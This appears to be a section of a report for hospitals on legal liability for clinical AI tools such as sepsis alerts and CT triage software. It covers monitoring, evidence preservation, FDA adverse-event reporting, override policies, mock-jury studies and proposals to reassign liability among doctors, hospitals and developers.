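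Monitoring a live alert is harder than testing a silent one, because the alert changes what staff do. Researchers often count a patient as having suspected infection when a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics. If the alert prompts doctors to order both for patients who don't need them, some false alerts will look correct. Wong and colleagues warn that this may have inflated their own results, although sepsis rates stayed close to past levels. Early treatment can also stop an illness from meeting the criteria for sepsis, which makes a useful alert look false. To help catch both errors, doctors can review a random sample of charts, including those of patients for whom the alert never fired.

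The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommend that the hospital's policy name who checks its AI tools, and that tools closer to clinical decisions be checked more often. Surveyors may look in the board's minutes for evidence that the board approved how often the hospital collects data. They also ask whether written contracts set out the contractor's part in the quality program. Conteh and colleagues reviewed hospital AI and found that continuous monitoring after launch was one of the practices hospitals underused.

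The hospital should agree in advance when it will withdraw a tool, for example if the monthly detection rate falls below 50% or a data feed fails. It also has to name someone who can switch the tool off at any hour. When the tool is off, the hospital has to tell nurses to return to manual screening, because they may otherwise assume that patients are well when no alerts appear. A court would compare the date the hospital learned of the problem with the date it acted, so the hospital should record both.

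### How many hospitals test, and what it costs

Many hospitals skip this testing. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that critical access hospitals, rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas tested least in the 2,425-hospital survey that found rates of 61% for local accuracy tests and 44% for bias tests. The survey came out in January 2025, so practice may have improved since. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* also found limited testing on local data.

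Such percentages depend on how a study defines testing. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* counted a hospital as testing only if it had evaluated most or all of its predictive tools. A looser definition could count a hospital that had tested one model out of 20. Neither definition accounts for the quality of the tests.

Reliable estimates of the cost per tool are scarce, so the figures here are hypothetical. If doctors review 500 charts for the sepsis trial at 15 minutes each and $150 an hour, the review costs $18,750. An analyst working 150 hours at $80 an hour adds $12,000, and reviewing another 100 charts each quarter adds $15,000 a year. The first year then costs about $46,000, and a hospital that tested and monitored 20 tools this way would spend about $900,000. Hospitals therefore have good reason to rate each tool's risk first and to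 test a scheduling tool much more lightly than a sepsis alert.

A small hospital also has too few patients to test a tool quickly. With 800 admissions a year and a sepsis rate of 5%, a 25-bed hospital would need two and a half years to collect 100 cases. It can pool results with similar hospitals, or ask the vendor to run the test on the hospital's data and show its calculations. Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that healthcare organisations have asked the federal government for help evaluating AI tools. So far, the duties of care remain with hospitals, some of which may be unable to do the statistics alone.

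### Preserving the evidence after an injury

If a pump injures a patient, staff can take it off the ward and lock it in a cupboard. Software may have changed by the next morning. The hospital should save the following before anyone corrects the fault:

- the data the tool received and the time each item arrived;
- its output, including a score too low to trigger an alert;
- the software version, threshold and alert settings in force;
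- who saw the output, when, and what they did, with any reasons they recorded.

The vendor may hold some of the evidence, so the hospital should write to it at once, request any logs the contract entitles the hospital to, and ask the vendor to keep a working copy of the old version. If the fault could injure someone else, staff can switch the tool off immediately and still preserve it.

A hospital that expects a lawsuit must legally keep relevant evidence and suspend any automatic deletion of it. In federal court, a judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic data were unfavourable if the hospital destroyed them to keep them from the patient. If the hospital lost the data through carelessness, the judge can order milder measures to repair the harm. Rules vary among state courts, which hear most malpractice cases.

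### Reporting deaths and serious injuries

Under 21 CFR Part 803, a hospital must report harm from medical devices, whatever the vendor does. According to LegalFix's *If I am a user facility, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, this duty begins when the hospital has information that "reasonably suggests" a device caused or may have contributed to a death. A similar test applies to serious injuries, which are those that threaten life, cause permanent damage, or need treatment to prevent it. The duty covers harm from mistakes in using a device as well as from defects in it.

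| Recipient | What the hospital sends | When |
|---|---|---|
| FDA and the manufacturer | Report of a death | Within 10 work days of becoming aware |
| Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | Report of a serious injury | Within 10 work days of becoming aware |
| FDA | Summary of the year's reports | By January 1 |
| Vendor, under the contract | Notice of the injury or claim | As the contract requires, often "promptly" |
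| Liability insurer | Notice of a claim, or of an injury likely to lead to one | As the policy requires |
| Patient or family | An explanation of what happened | As soon as possible, and within any state deadline |

FindLaw reproduces the 10-day reporting limits. If a nurse learns on Monday, March 1, 2027 that a patient's death may involve the sepsis alert, the report is due ten work days later, on Monday, March 15. The period starts when medical staff become aware, including doctors who are formally affiliated with the hospital but not employed by it. If an independent radiologist knows about the event but delays telling the risk manager, the hospital can lose most of its time to report. The hospital can report before finishing its investigation, because the report has to contain only what it reasonably knows, according to eCFR's *If I am a user facility, what information must I submit*.

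The hospital probably has to report the injury of the woman whose bleed the CT program failed to flag, even though the radiologist also missed it. It does not have to report problems with the scribe while the scribe only drafts notes. If the vendor of the sepsis alert denies that it is a device, reporting is still the cautious choice, because the duty depends on the law, not the vendor's opinion. Reporting carries little legal risk, because a report is not an admission of fault and federal law generally keeps hospitals' reports out of private lawsuits, unless the person reporting knew the information was false.

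Hospitals do not have to tell the FDA about a malfunction that injured nobody. The manufacturer must report it within 30 calendar days if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*. A hospital that tells the vendor about a near miss can therefore trigger the vendor's duty to report it. The hospital can also report it voluntarily to the FDA or to a patient safety organisation, so that other hospitals hear of it.

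All this depends on someone realising that software was involved. Staff reviewing the woman's case might see only a radiologist's mistake, because the software did not flag her scan. A hospital can add questions to its standard injury review about which AI tools were running and what each one produced. The device rules require it to keep a file on each reportable event for two years, but it should keep these files as long as its other evidence.

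The hospital should notify the vendor and its own liability insurer before the investigation ends, and include only facts it has confirmed. The insurer may refuse a claim reported after the policy has ended.

Patients are also entitled to be told about the injury. Pennsylvania, for example, requires hospitals to disclose a serious event in writing within seven days. The explanation should mention the software if it may have contributed. Mello notes that the use of AI will come to light in litigation anyway, and a family that first learns of it from a lawyer may reasonably wonder whether the hospital withheld anything else.

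## Setting rules for when clinicians follow or override the tool

The example hospital's trial of its sepsis alert found that about five alerts in six were false. Nurses and doctors have to decide whether to act on each one, and a radiologist has to decide what to do when the software flags a scan that looks clean. If the decision turns out badly, the patient's lawyer will ask why the clinician followed the software, or why they didn't. The hospital pays for its employees' negligence, so it has good reason to decide in advance how staff should handle disagreements with the software.

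### Four possible cases

| | Clinician follows the tool | Clinician overrides the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is right** | Little risk, because the patient gets the right care | The highest risk: the patient goes untreated, and the record shows that the software caught the problem |
| **Tool is wrong** | Real risk, because the clinician still answers for the decision | Little risk, because the patient gets the right care |

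Negligence requires an injury, so the two low-risk cases rarely lead to a lawsuit. But clinicians only learn afterwards which case they were in. In Texas McCombs' *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI*, the management researcher Shefali Patil points out that doctors can face blame both for ignoring good advice and for following bad advice, and that they don't control which systems the hospital buys.

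A tool can raise a false alarm or miss something. A radiologist who follows a false alarm may order a needless scan, which seldom justifies a lawsuit. Misses are more dangerous and harder to notice, because the software shows nothing and the radiologist reads the scan a little faster than usual.

Courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who blame a tool, but the public may be fairly lenient toward a doctor who followed bad advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested public reactions with 2,000 US adults, and *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202. Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer whose doctor asked the hospital's AI about a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard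 dose or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

Doctors who accepted the AI's advice to give the standard dose got the best average rating (5.45), and those who rejected it got the worst (4.74). When the AI recommended an unusual dose, the ratings for accepting (5.16) and rejecting (5.03) its advice were statistically equivalent. Even the lowest rating was above the midpoint of the scale. Because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German physicians. They too preferred the doctor who accepted standard advice. The scenario concerns a choice of treatment, though, and a radiologist who misses something the software found is in a different position.

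### When the radiologist rejects a correct flag

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues tested that position in an experiment published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. In the experiment, 652 people read about a lawsuit over a missed brain bleed, and 682 others read about one over a missed lung cancer. Each participant saw one of five randomly assigned versions and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the full results. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

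| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the finding | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned that 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the finding | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and jurors learned that 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The defence did 17 points worse in the brain bleed case and 14 points worse in the cancer case when the radiologist had rejected a correct AI flag. When the AI missed the same finding as the radiologist, the result was not clearly different from using no AI.

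Telling jurors the error rate helped the radiologist a great deal in the brain bleed case. The cancer results pointed the same way, but with about 136 people per version, gaps of six or seven points could easily be chance. The evidence that error rates protect radiologists therefore comes mostly from the brain bleed case. Bernstein told Brown University that people tend to think AI gets everything right and sympathise more with radiologists once they know it makes mistakes. That explains the effect of the 50% figure better than the effect of the 1% figure, which makes the tool sound very reliable. Jurors given the 1% figure may have reasoned that a bleed missed by such a good tool must have been hard to see.

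Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study published in Nature Health in March 2026. Researchers gave 282 people the brain bleed case, in which the AI correctly flagged the scan. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of participants found against the radiologist who read it once, and 53% against the one who read it twice. In the earlier study, 56.3% found against a radiologist who worked without AI, so an independent first reading may remove most of the added risk of being found liable for disagreeing with the AI.

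Patil, with Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers of Johns Hopkins, argued in JAMA Health Forum in 2025 that blame falls unfairly on physicians. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), they cite research in which people consistently held physicians more liable than healthcare organisations, AI vendors or regulators. Their article is an opinion piece, but other surveys support its claim about blame. *From Assistance to Autonomy* reports that the public mostly holds physicians responsible, while physicians more often point to developers and institutions. Patil and colleagues want hospitals to take on more of the burden by giving doctors checklists, tracking which uses of AI work well, and training staff in simulations.

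### What mock juries can and cannot show

The participants in these experiments read a short text alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, see the scan after someone has pointed out the bleed, and deliberate before they vote. Leonard Berlin, a radiologist quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observed that once lay jurors can see an abnormality, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. A software mark on the exact spot could make that even harder. The defence could respond by having an expert show the jury all the false marks the radiologist rightly dismissed that month. The experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

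The percentages also don't measure a patient's chance of winning, because participants decided only whether the radiologist had been careless, and a real patient must also prove that the carelessness caused the injury. If 73% of people lean towards the patient, a jury of 12 starts with about nine on the patient's side, compared with about seven at 56%. Many states require nine or ten votes for a civil verdict, so the difference could matter a great deal.

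Most malpractice cases settle, and the terms are rarely public. Mock-jury experiments are still relevant to settlements because lawyers negotiate based on what they expect a jury to do. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) described the risk to Axios readers in November, and lawyers on both sides are likely to know about it. A patient's lawyer who finds in the record that a clinician rejected the tool's flag will probably ask for more money. The experiments are therefore good evidence of which facts make a case harder to defend, though they are a poor guide to what it will cost.

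### Why "use your own judgement" is weak protection

A one-sentence policy telling staff that the software is only an aid and that they must use their own judgement would do little about automation bias, which is over-reliance on software. The FDA is concerned about this bias in urgent decisions.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a mid-2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six suggestions.

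Physicians given sound suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound suggestions and 76.1% with flawed ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it didn't stop flawed suggestions from lowering physicians' scores. Few hospitals give their staff 20 hours of training.

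Experience doesn't prevent clinicians from following wrong suggestions either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The AI was simulated and its suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, so the effect may differ in size in a real hospital.

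Changing what clinicians see seems to work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT's suggestions, three of which were flawed. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion, based on assessments by three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The true benefit could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points, but the hospital could reasonably ask its vendors for a similar warning on doubtful results.

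The effort needed to override the tool also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra work. If a nurse can accept an alert with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the hospital is encouraging the over-reliance that its policy warns against.

A bare instruction not to rely too much on the software is also poor evidence in court, because it shows that the hospital knew staff might do so and took no other steps to prevent it.

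### Rules the hospital can adopt

A useful policy states what happens when the clinician and the tool disagree. For the example hospital it could look like this:

| Situation | What staff do | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| The CT program flags a scan that looks clean | The radiologist looks again, and a second radiologist reads the scan before the patient goes home | Both readings with their times, and a one-line reason |
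| The sepsis alert fires for a patient who seems well | The nurse examines the patient and calls a doctor if any warning sign on an agreed list is present | The findings, a reason chosen from a short menu, and the time of the next check |
| The scribe's draft is wrong | The doctor corrects it before signing, on the day of the visit | The corrected note, plus a report if the error could have harmed the patient |

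The policy also has to cover cases the tool doesn't flag. It should have radiologists read unflagged scans as fully as flagged ones and let a worried nurse call a doctor without an alert. Clinicians also need to review the scribe's drafts promptly because they may remember less about a patient than if they had written the note themselves, as the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns.

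The Nature Health study supports having the radiologist form an opinion before seeing the AI's result. This is hard to do with a program that moves suspicious scans up the list, because the radiologist can guess why a scan is at the top. The hospital can at least hide any AI marks on the image until the radiologist has recorded a first impression. Because the FDA cleared the program only to set the reading order, the policy should treat a flag as a reason to look again, never as a diagnosis.

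Suppose the 2,000 head scans in the earlier example are a year's work. The program flags 95 clean scans, and the radiologist misses four of the bleeds it flags. A second radiologist who reviews these disagreements would read 99 scans a year, or about two a week. At five minutes each, that takes just over eight hours a year. If no second radiologist is available at night, the policy has to specify whether a remote service reads the scan or the patient stays until morning.

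Some evidence suggests that a second opinion would sort these cases well. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a tool on children with brittle bones. When five or more radiologists contradicted the tool, they were right in 76 of 86 cases. But a lone radiologist is less reliable than a majority, and the tool may have struggled with an unusual disease. In breast screening, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision after a wrong AI reading as after a wrong human one. However, using AI as first reader was less accurate overall, at 80.8% against 85.0%. The paper also cites a trial in which replacing one radiologist with AI increased the number of cases that needed a further decision by 38%.

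A second reader can also make both people less careful if each assumes the other will catch a mistake, a concern about sharing responsibility raised in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. The second radiologist should therefore write down a conclusion before seeing the first radiologist's, and the policy should name the person who makes the final decision.

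The hospital needs two error rates for each software version of each tool, measured on its own patients. The *false discovery rate* is the share of flags that are wrong, and the *false omission rate* is the share of unflagged patients who have the condition. The CT program's false discovery rate is 50% (95 of 190 flags), and its false omission rate is about 0.3% (5 of 1,810 unflagged scans). In the hospital's trial of the sepsis alert, the rates were 83% (285 of 345) and 2.4% (40 of 1,655).

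A false omission rate means little without the overall rate of the disease. If only 1% of patients have a bleed, a program that never flags anyone also has a false omission rate of 1%, the figure that impressed the mock jurors. In the sepsis trial, 5% of all patients had sepsis, and patients without an alert still had half that risk. Nurses should also know the overall rate.

Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on both studies, says in AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) that simple error rates can strongly influence jurors. These rates may help one defendant and hurt another. A radiologist who rejected a correct flag will want the jury to hear that half the program's flags are false, and the patient's lawyer may then ask the hospital why it bought the program. The hospital and the independent radiologists should agree in advance that both can use the figures.

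In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein said that reading scans twice takes longer, and that each practice has to weigh the delay against the lower legal risk. The hospital can time its own checks during its pilot. At the trial's rate, the sepsis alert would fire about 3,450 times a year. If a nurse takes ten minutes to check each alert, the hospital has to staff 575 hours a year for this work.

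### Telling patients

Some states have statutes that require notices about AI. Separately, the older duty of informed consent requires doctors to give patients the information they need to decide about a treatment, mainly its risks and the alternatives. In some states, doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, and in others, what reasonable doctors would disclose. Neither standard usually requires doctors to describe every instrument they use, and courts have given little guidance on AI.

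A sensible rule is to tell patients when the tool's output affects a choice they are making. The woman in the emergency department doesn't need to be told how the reading list was ordered. But if an AI recommends an unusual chemotherapy dose, the patient would probably want to know where the recommendation came from, what the usual dose is and why the doctor agrees. Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, suggests that doctors also explain relevant gaps in the tool's data, such as having few patients like this one.

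Patients in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* also insisted on an identifiable doctor who is responsible for decisions. Of the 524 people in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 81.1% were very or extremely concerned that future doctors would rely too much on AI.

Knowing what to say is harder when the doctor and the tool disagree. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 adults to imagine getting lung scan results. When the radiologist recommended less testing than the AI, 47.9% chose to follow the radiologist, compared with 63% to 64.5% in the other versions of the scenario. There was no such drop when the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI.

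Disclosing a rejected flag can therefore reduce trust, but withholding it will look worse if the patient later finds it in the record. Madanay and colleagues didn't test whether an explanation helps. With the radiologist's one-line reason, the emergency doctor can tell the patient that the software marked a bright spot, that two radiologists think it is harmless calcium, and that the patient should come back at once if the headache gets worse. The instruction to come back protects the patient even if both radiologists are wrong.

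### The case against recording and testing too much

Many doctors would rather write less about their reasoning. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) describes physicians who worried that a recorded reason could be used against them. One imagined having to explain which guidelines a rejected recommendation had failed to match. These worries are reasonable, because a hurried note can be wrong, and a stock phrase repeated 50 times a week suggests that the doctor didn't consider each case.

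However, leaving out the reason doesn't hide the disagreement. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, so the jury might see a flag with no explanation of why the clinician overrode it. A short factual reason, such as "calcification, unchanged since 2024", is safer than no reason or a paragraph defending the decision. This advice is a judgement about how trials work, because the mock-jury experiments did not test written reasons.

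The amount clinicians have to write should depend on the risk. The sepsis alert would produce about 2,850 false alarms a year. Typing a two-minute explanation for each would take nurses 95 hours, while a ten-second menu choice would take eight. Aiersilan proposes making clinicians justify agreeing with the tool as well as disagreeing. That would remove the incentive to accept the tool's advice, but with nine or ten alerts a day it would probably produce a lot of copied text. The hospital could instead ask for written reasons for both agreeing and disagreeing in only a small random sample of alerts.

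Clinicians may also be tempted to order a test whenever the software raises a flag. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers on the jury studies, told Penn State that the consequences of disagreeing with AI are now so serious that radiologists have an incentive not to, and that patients suffer anxiety, discomfort and extra tests as a result. Patients' reactions in the lung scan experiment add to this incentive. In the economic model by Luan and colleagues, physicians overuse AI when their liability is large.

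For the CT program, repeating the scan after every disagreement would add 99 scans a year to find four bleeds. The second radiologist might find three of the four without additional radiation. The policy can therefore state that a second reading is enough and that a repeat scan needs a clinical reason, such as worsening symptoms or blood thinner use.

According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in JAMA argues that when AI is consistently better than humans, human correction is likely to make its results worse. If that becomes true of a tool, encouraging clinicians to override it would harm patients. The hospital can check by counting how often second readers and later diagnoses show that overrides were right. But if half of a program's flags are wrong, radiologists who never override it would be wrong far more often than they are now.

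## Proposals to move liability between doctors, hospitals and developers

A hospital's rules can change how clinicians use a tool, but only courts and legislators can change who has to pay an injured patient. Doctors, hospitals and developers each want to move liability towards the other two.

### The doctors' case

On October 29, 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, published an issue brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities for clinical AI. The AMA argues that physicians can't be expected to prevent a tool from harming patients when others control so much of its development and deployment (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical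 AI harms patients*).

Two weeks later the AMA adopted a policy calling for new federal and state laws. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes three demands:

- protection for physicians when an AI product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended;
- a requirement that AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data;
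- responsibility for hospitals, insurers and vendors that require the use of a specific product, if that use leads to a harmful error.

Doctors often can't check what a tool relied on. In the AMA's example, an AI system recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor has no way to verify the inputs. An employed doctor usually didn't choose the tool either. An earlier AMA policy, reported by MedTech Dive, would have made developers liable for errors by autonomous AI. The new policy also protects doctors who use tools that only give advice.

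The principles of the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors, would make the physician solely liable, former AMA president Jesse Ehrenfeld told Law360. This approach gives the patient one identifiable person to hold responsible. But Glenn Cohen, a Harvard health law professor, was surprised by how much it emphasized physicians and suggested that hospitals should carry some liability if they buy or implement AI poorly.

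The phrase "as intended" is the problem with the AMA's shield. The example hospital's CT program is meant to be used with a radiologist fully reading every scan. A radiologist who reads an unflagged scan and misses a bleed has therefore used the program as intended, but the misreading still harmed the patient. If the shield covers that case, the patient loses the claim that is easiest to prove and has to prove a defect in the software instead. Compulsory insurance would help the developer pay a judgment, but the patient would still have to prove the defect.

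The wording of a law that protects doctors also affects whether the hospital is liable. If the law only bars suits against the doctor, the hospital may still have to pay for the doctor's negligence, because an employer generally can't use an employee's personal immunity as its own defence. If the law declares that the doctor was not negligent, the hospital is not vicariously liable either.

It can also be hard to tell whether a hospital requires a tool. A hospital could call its scribe optional and then schedule visits so tightly that no doctor can manage without it. Still, the distinction between required and optional tools has some support among lawyers. For *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026), Mansi, Kim and colleagues wrote seven scenarios with two lawyers, then asked eight other lawyers to analyse them in legal memos and short interviews. In the resulting flowchart, a doctor whose workplace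 requires a tool needs to investigate it less than a doctor who chose it.

In one of the study's scenarios, a health record system sends a doctor's message to an outside language model for translation without first removing the patient's details. The doctor can't read the translation or see what the software sent. The hospital can check before buying whether the vendor has signed a privacy agreement and what it covers, which suggests the hospital is better placed to reduce this risk. However, nearly every lawyer worked on a different scenario, so the results are individual opinions and can't predict how courts will rule.

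### The developers' and hospitals' cases

Developers argue that they don't control how a hospital uses the tool, how many nurses are on duty, or which patients it treats. The Epic sepsis model is good evidence for this, because the alert threshold it needed differed widely between health systems, and no developer could know the right one without the hospital's data. A developer that paid for every injury would also be paying for harm caused by its customers' staffing decisions.

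However, developers can learn things that no single customer knows. Cerner had received a complaint about its order screen from a doctor at another hospital years before the injury in *Lowe*. A developer can also influence use through design, for example by building software that cannot run until the hospital has tested a threshold. According to Bettelheim, the device trade group AdvaMed opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. That objection is reasonable for low-risk products but weak for a sepsis alert, since developers themselves argue that many failures arise after the sale.

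Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because flaws in a "black box" are hard to identify. The example hospital learned from its silent trial how many septic patients its alert missed, but not why, and it could not repair the model.

A hospital can count the cases a sepsis model misses without seeing inside the model, because it knows which patients turned out to have sepsis. The developer doesn't know this unless the hospital shares its records. Monitoring therefore works best if the hospital supplies the outcomes and the developer compares them across customers and fixes any faults. Small hospitals have the strongest case for relief from monitoring duties, since some would need years to collect enough cases to judge a model.

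### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

According to Tanner, the AMA says accountability should fall on the party best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce harm. This resembles a test proposed by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

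Who the law holds liable matters more because patients aren't part of the negotiation and a small hospital has little power over its record vendor. If everyone could bargain freely, a hospital could pay the developer to fix a fault, or the developer could pay the hospital to watch for it, whichever of them was liable.

Suppose 200 hospitals use the same sepsis alert. The figures for three kinds of error are invented, except those carried over from earlier examples.

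**A flawed model.** The alert misses patients whose medicines suppress fever. The developer can retrain and retest it for $400,000, or $2,000 per hospital. If each hospital looked for the flaw on its own, at the $46,000 estimated earlier for a year of testing, the total would be $9.2 million, and none of them could repair the model.

One hospital copies its threshold from another and misses many more cases than it expected. An analyst could have compared thresholds on the hospital's stored records in 40 hours, for $3,200. The developer couldn't have done this without the hospital's data. But if its software suggested the bad threshold without a warning, the developer could also have prevented some of the harm at little cost.

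Suppose a nurse ignores a correct alert that would have taken ten minutes to check. If the hospital gave nurses enough time to check alerts, the nurse could have prevented the harm most cheaply. But checking every alert takes 575 hours a year, which costs $34,500 at $60 an hour. If the hospital never staffed those hours, some alerts were bound to go unchecked, and the hospital could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

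| Error | Cheapest preventer | Who tends to pay under present US law |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed model | The developer | Often the hospital or a clinician, because defects are hard to prove |
| Bad threshold | The hospital, sometimes with the developer | The hospital |
| Ignored alert | The nurse, or the hospital if it didn't provide the time | The hospital, as employer or for its own negligence |

Current law therefore differs most from the test when a model is flawed. A reform aimed at those cases would leave the hospital responsible for its settings and staffing.

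One limit of the test is that many injuries have two causes, each of which a different party could have prevented. If the developer always paid, hospitals would have less reason to test their tools, and if hospitals always paid, developers would have less reason to improve them. Dividing the cost by fault preserves both incentives but makes lawsuits longer. Another limit is that liability deters a company only up to what it can pay. A start-up with $5 million in insurance and assets would lose no more from causing $50 million of harm than from causing $5 million.

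### How liability changes behaviour

Two theoretical papers examine how liability affects the people and companies that bear it. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, consider a doctor who gets advice from an AI that gives no reasons. The doctor is not liable for following correct advice or rejecting wrong advice. A doctor who rejects correct advice bears the full liability, *L*. A doctor who follows wrong advice bears a smaller share, *S*, because the manufacturer may have to pay the rest.

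Suppose a doctor pays *S* for agreeing with an AI that is wrong and *L* for disagreeing with one that is right. If the AI is right with probability *p*, agreeing costs the doctor (1 − *p*) × *S* on average and disagreeing costs *p* × *L*, so agreeing is cheaper whenever *p* is greater than *S* / (*S* + *L*). If *S* is $500,000 and *L* is $1 million, agreeing is cheaper with any AI that is right more than a third of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, agreeing costs $50,000 on average and disagreeing costs $900,000.

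The paper warns that opaque AI could therefore become a new form of defensive medicine, in which doctors follow the software to protect themselves. It argues that reliable explanations would let doctors use their expertise to judge each recommendation. However, the payoffs are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that the doctor knows nothing about the case. If a radiologist has good reason to think a flag has only a 5% chance of being right, agreeing costs $475,000 on average and disagreeing costs $50,000, so the radiologist should reject the flag.

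Under this model, the AMA's shield has a problem. If doctors faced no liability for following wrong advice, *S* would be zero, and a doctor who cared only about liability would follow an AI that was almost always wrong. To avoid this, a statute would also have to protect doctors who reject the tool's advice for a good reason. The phrase "as intended" could cover that, but only if legislators define it that way.

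The model by Luan and colleagues adds the developer's response. The physician chooses between two treatments, only one of which is right, and faces a penalty for following a wrong recommendation if the patient belongs to a group for which the tool is less accurate. Suppose the physician is 60% sure of treatment A, but a tool that is 70% accurate for this patient's group recommends B. By Bayes' rule, the chance that B is right becomes 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18), or about 61%. Without a penalty, the physician should choose B. With a penalty, B is the better choice only if the penalty is less than about 56% of the benefit of the right treatment, ignoring fees and the cost of using the tool. If the tool is 80% accurate, this limit rises to about 167%.

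A more accurate tool remains viable under a larger penalty, so a large enough penalty leads the firm to improve the tool for these patients or make it equally accurate for both groups. But requiring equal accuracy alone can hurt both groups. Because improvements cost more for one group, the firm may comply by making the tool only slightly better for that group and much less accurate for the other.

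The paper uses "physician" for any provider, so the same reasoning applies to a hospital. That reasoning holds only if the developer loses money when the tool is used less. A hospital that pays a flat annual fee puts little pressure on the developer until the contract comes up for renewal. The model also assumes that physicians know the tool's accuracy for each group, which will become less realistic when the federal model card requirement ends.

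### Bills in Congress and the states

Two federal bills would move liability in opposite directions. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect AI developers from civil lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their products at work. To qualify, developers would have to publish a model card and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and keep both up to date. The protection wouldn't cover reckless conduct. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings.

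Neither bill appears to have become law. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027, though their sponsors could reintroduce them.

Under the RISE Act, the woman whose brain bleed the CT program failed to flag could lose her claim against the developer, leaving the radiologist and the hospital to pay even if the model was badly flawed. The bill would give hospitals information that many lack, but knowing about a flaw doesn't enable a hospital to fix it. By the cheapest-preventer test, the bill puts the cost of flawed models on the wrong party.

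The AI LEAD Act fits the test better because it would settle whether software is a product. A federal claim could in principle also avoid section 521, which blocks only state requirements for medical devices. But a patient would still have to show what was wrong with the model and that a better one would have flagged her scan. Under the bill, a hospital that substantially modified a system would also face much the same liability as a developer, so retraining its sepsis alert would increase its risk.

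A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers liable to people other than the tool's user if the AI behaved in a way that would be negligent in a human. Patients would normally qualify, since the hospital is the user. The legislature didn't pass the bill that year.

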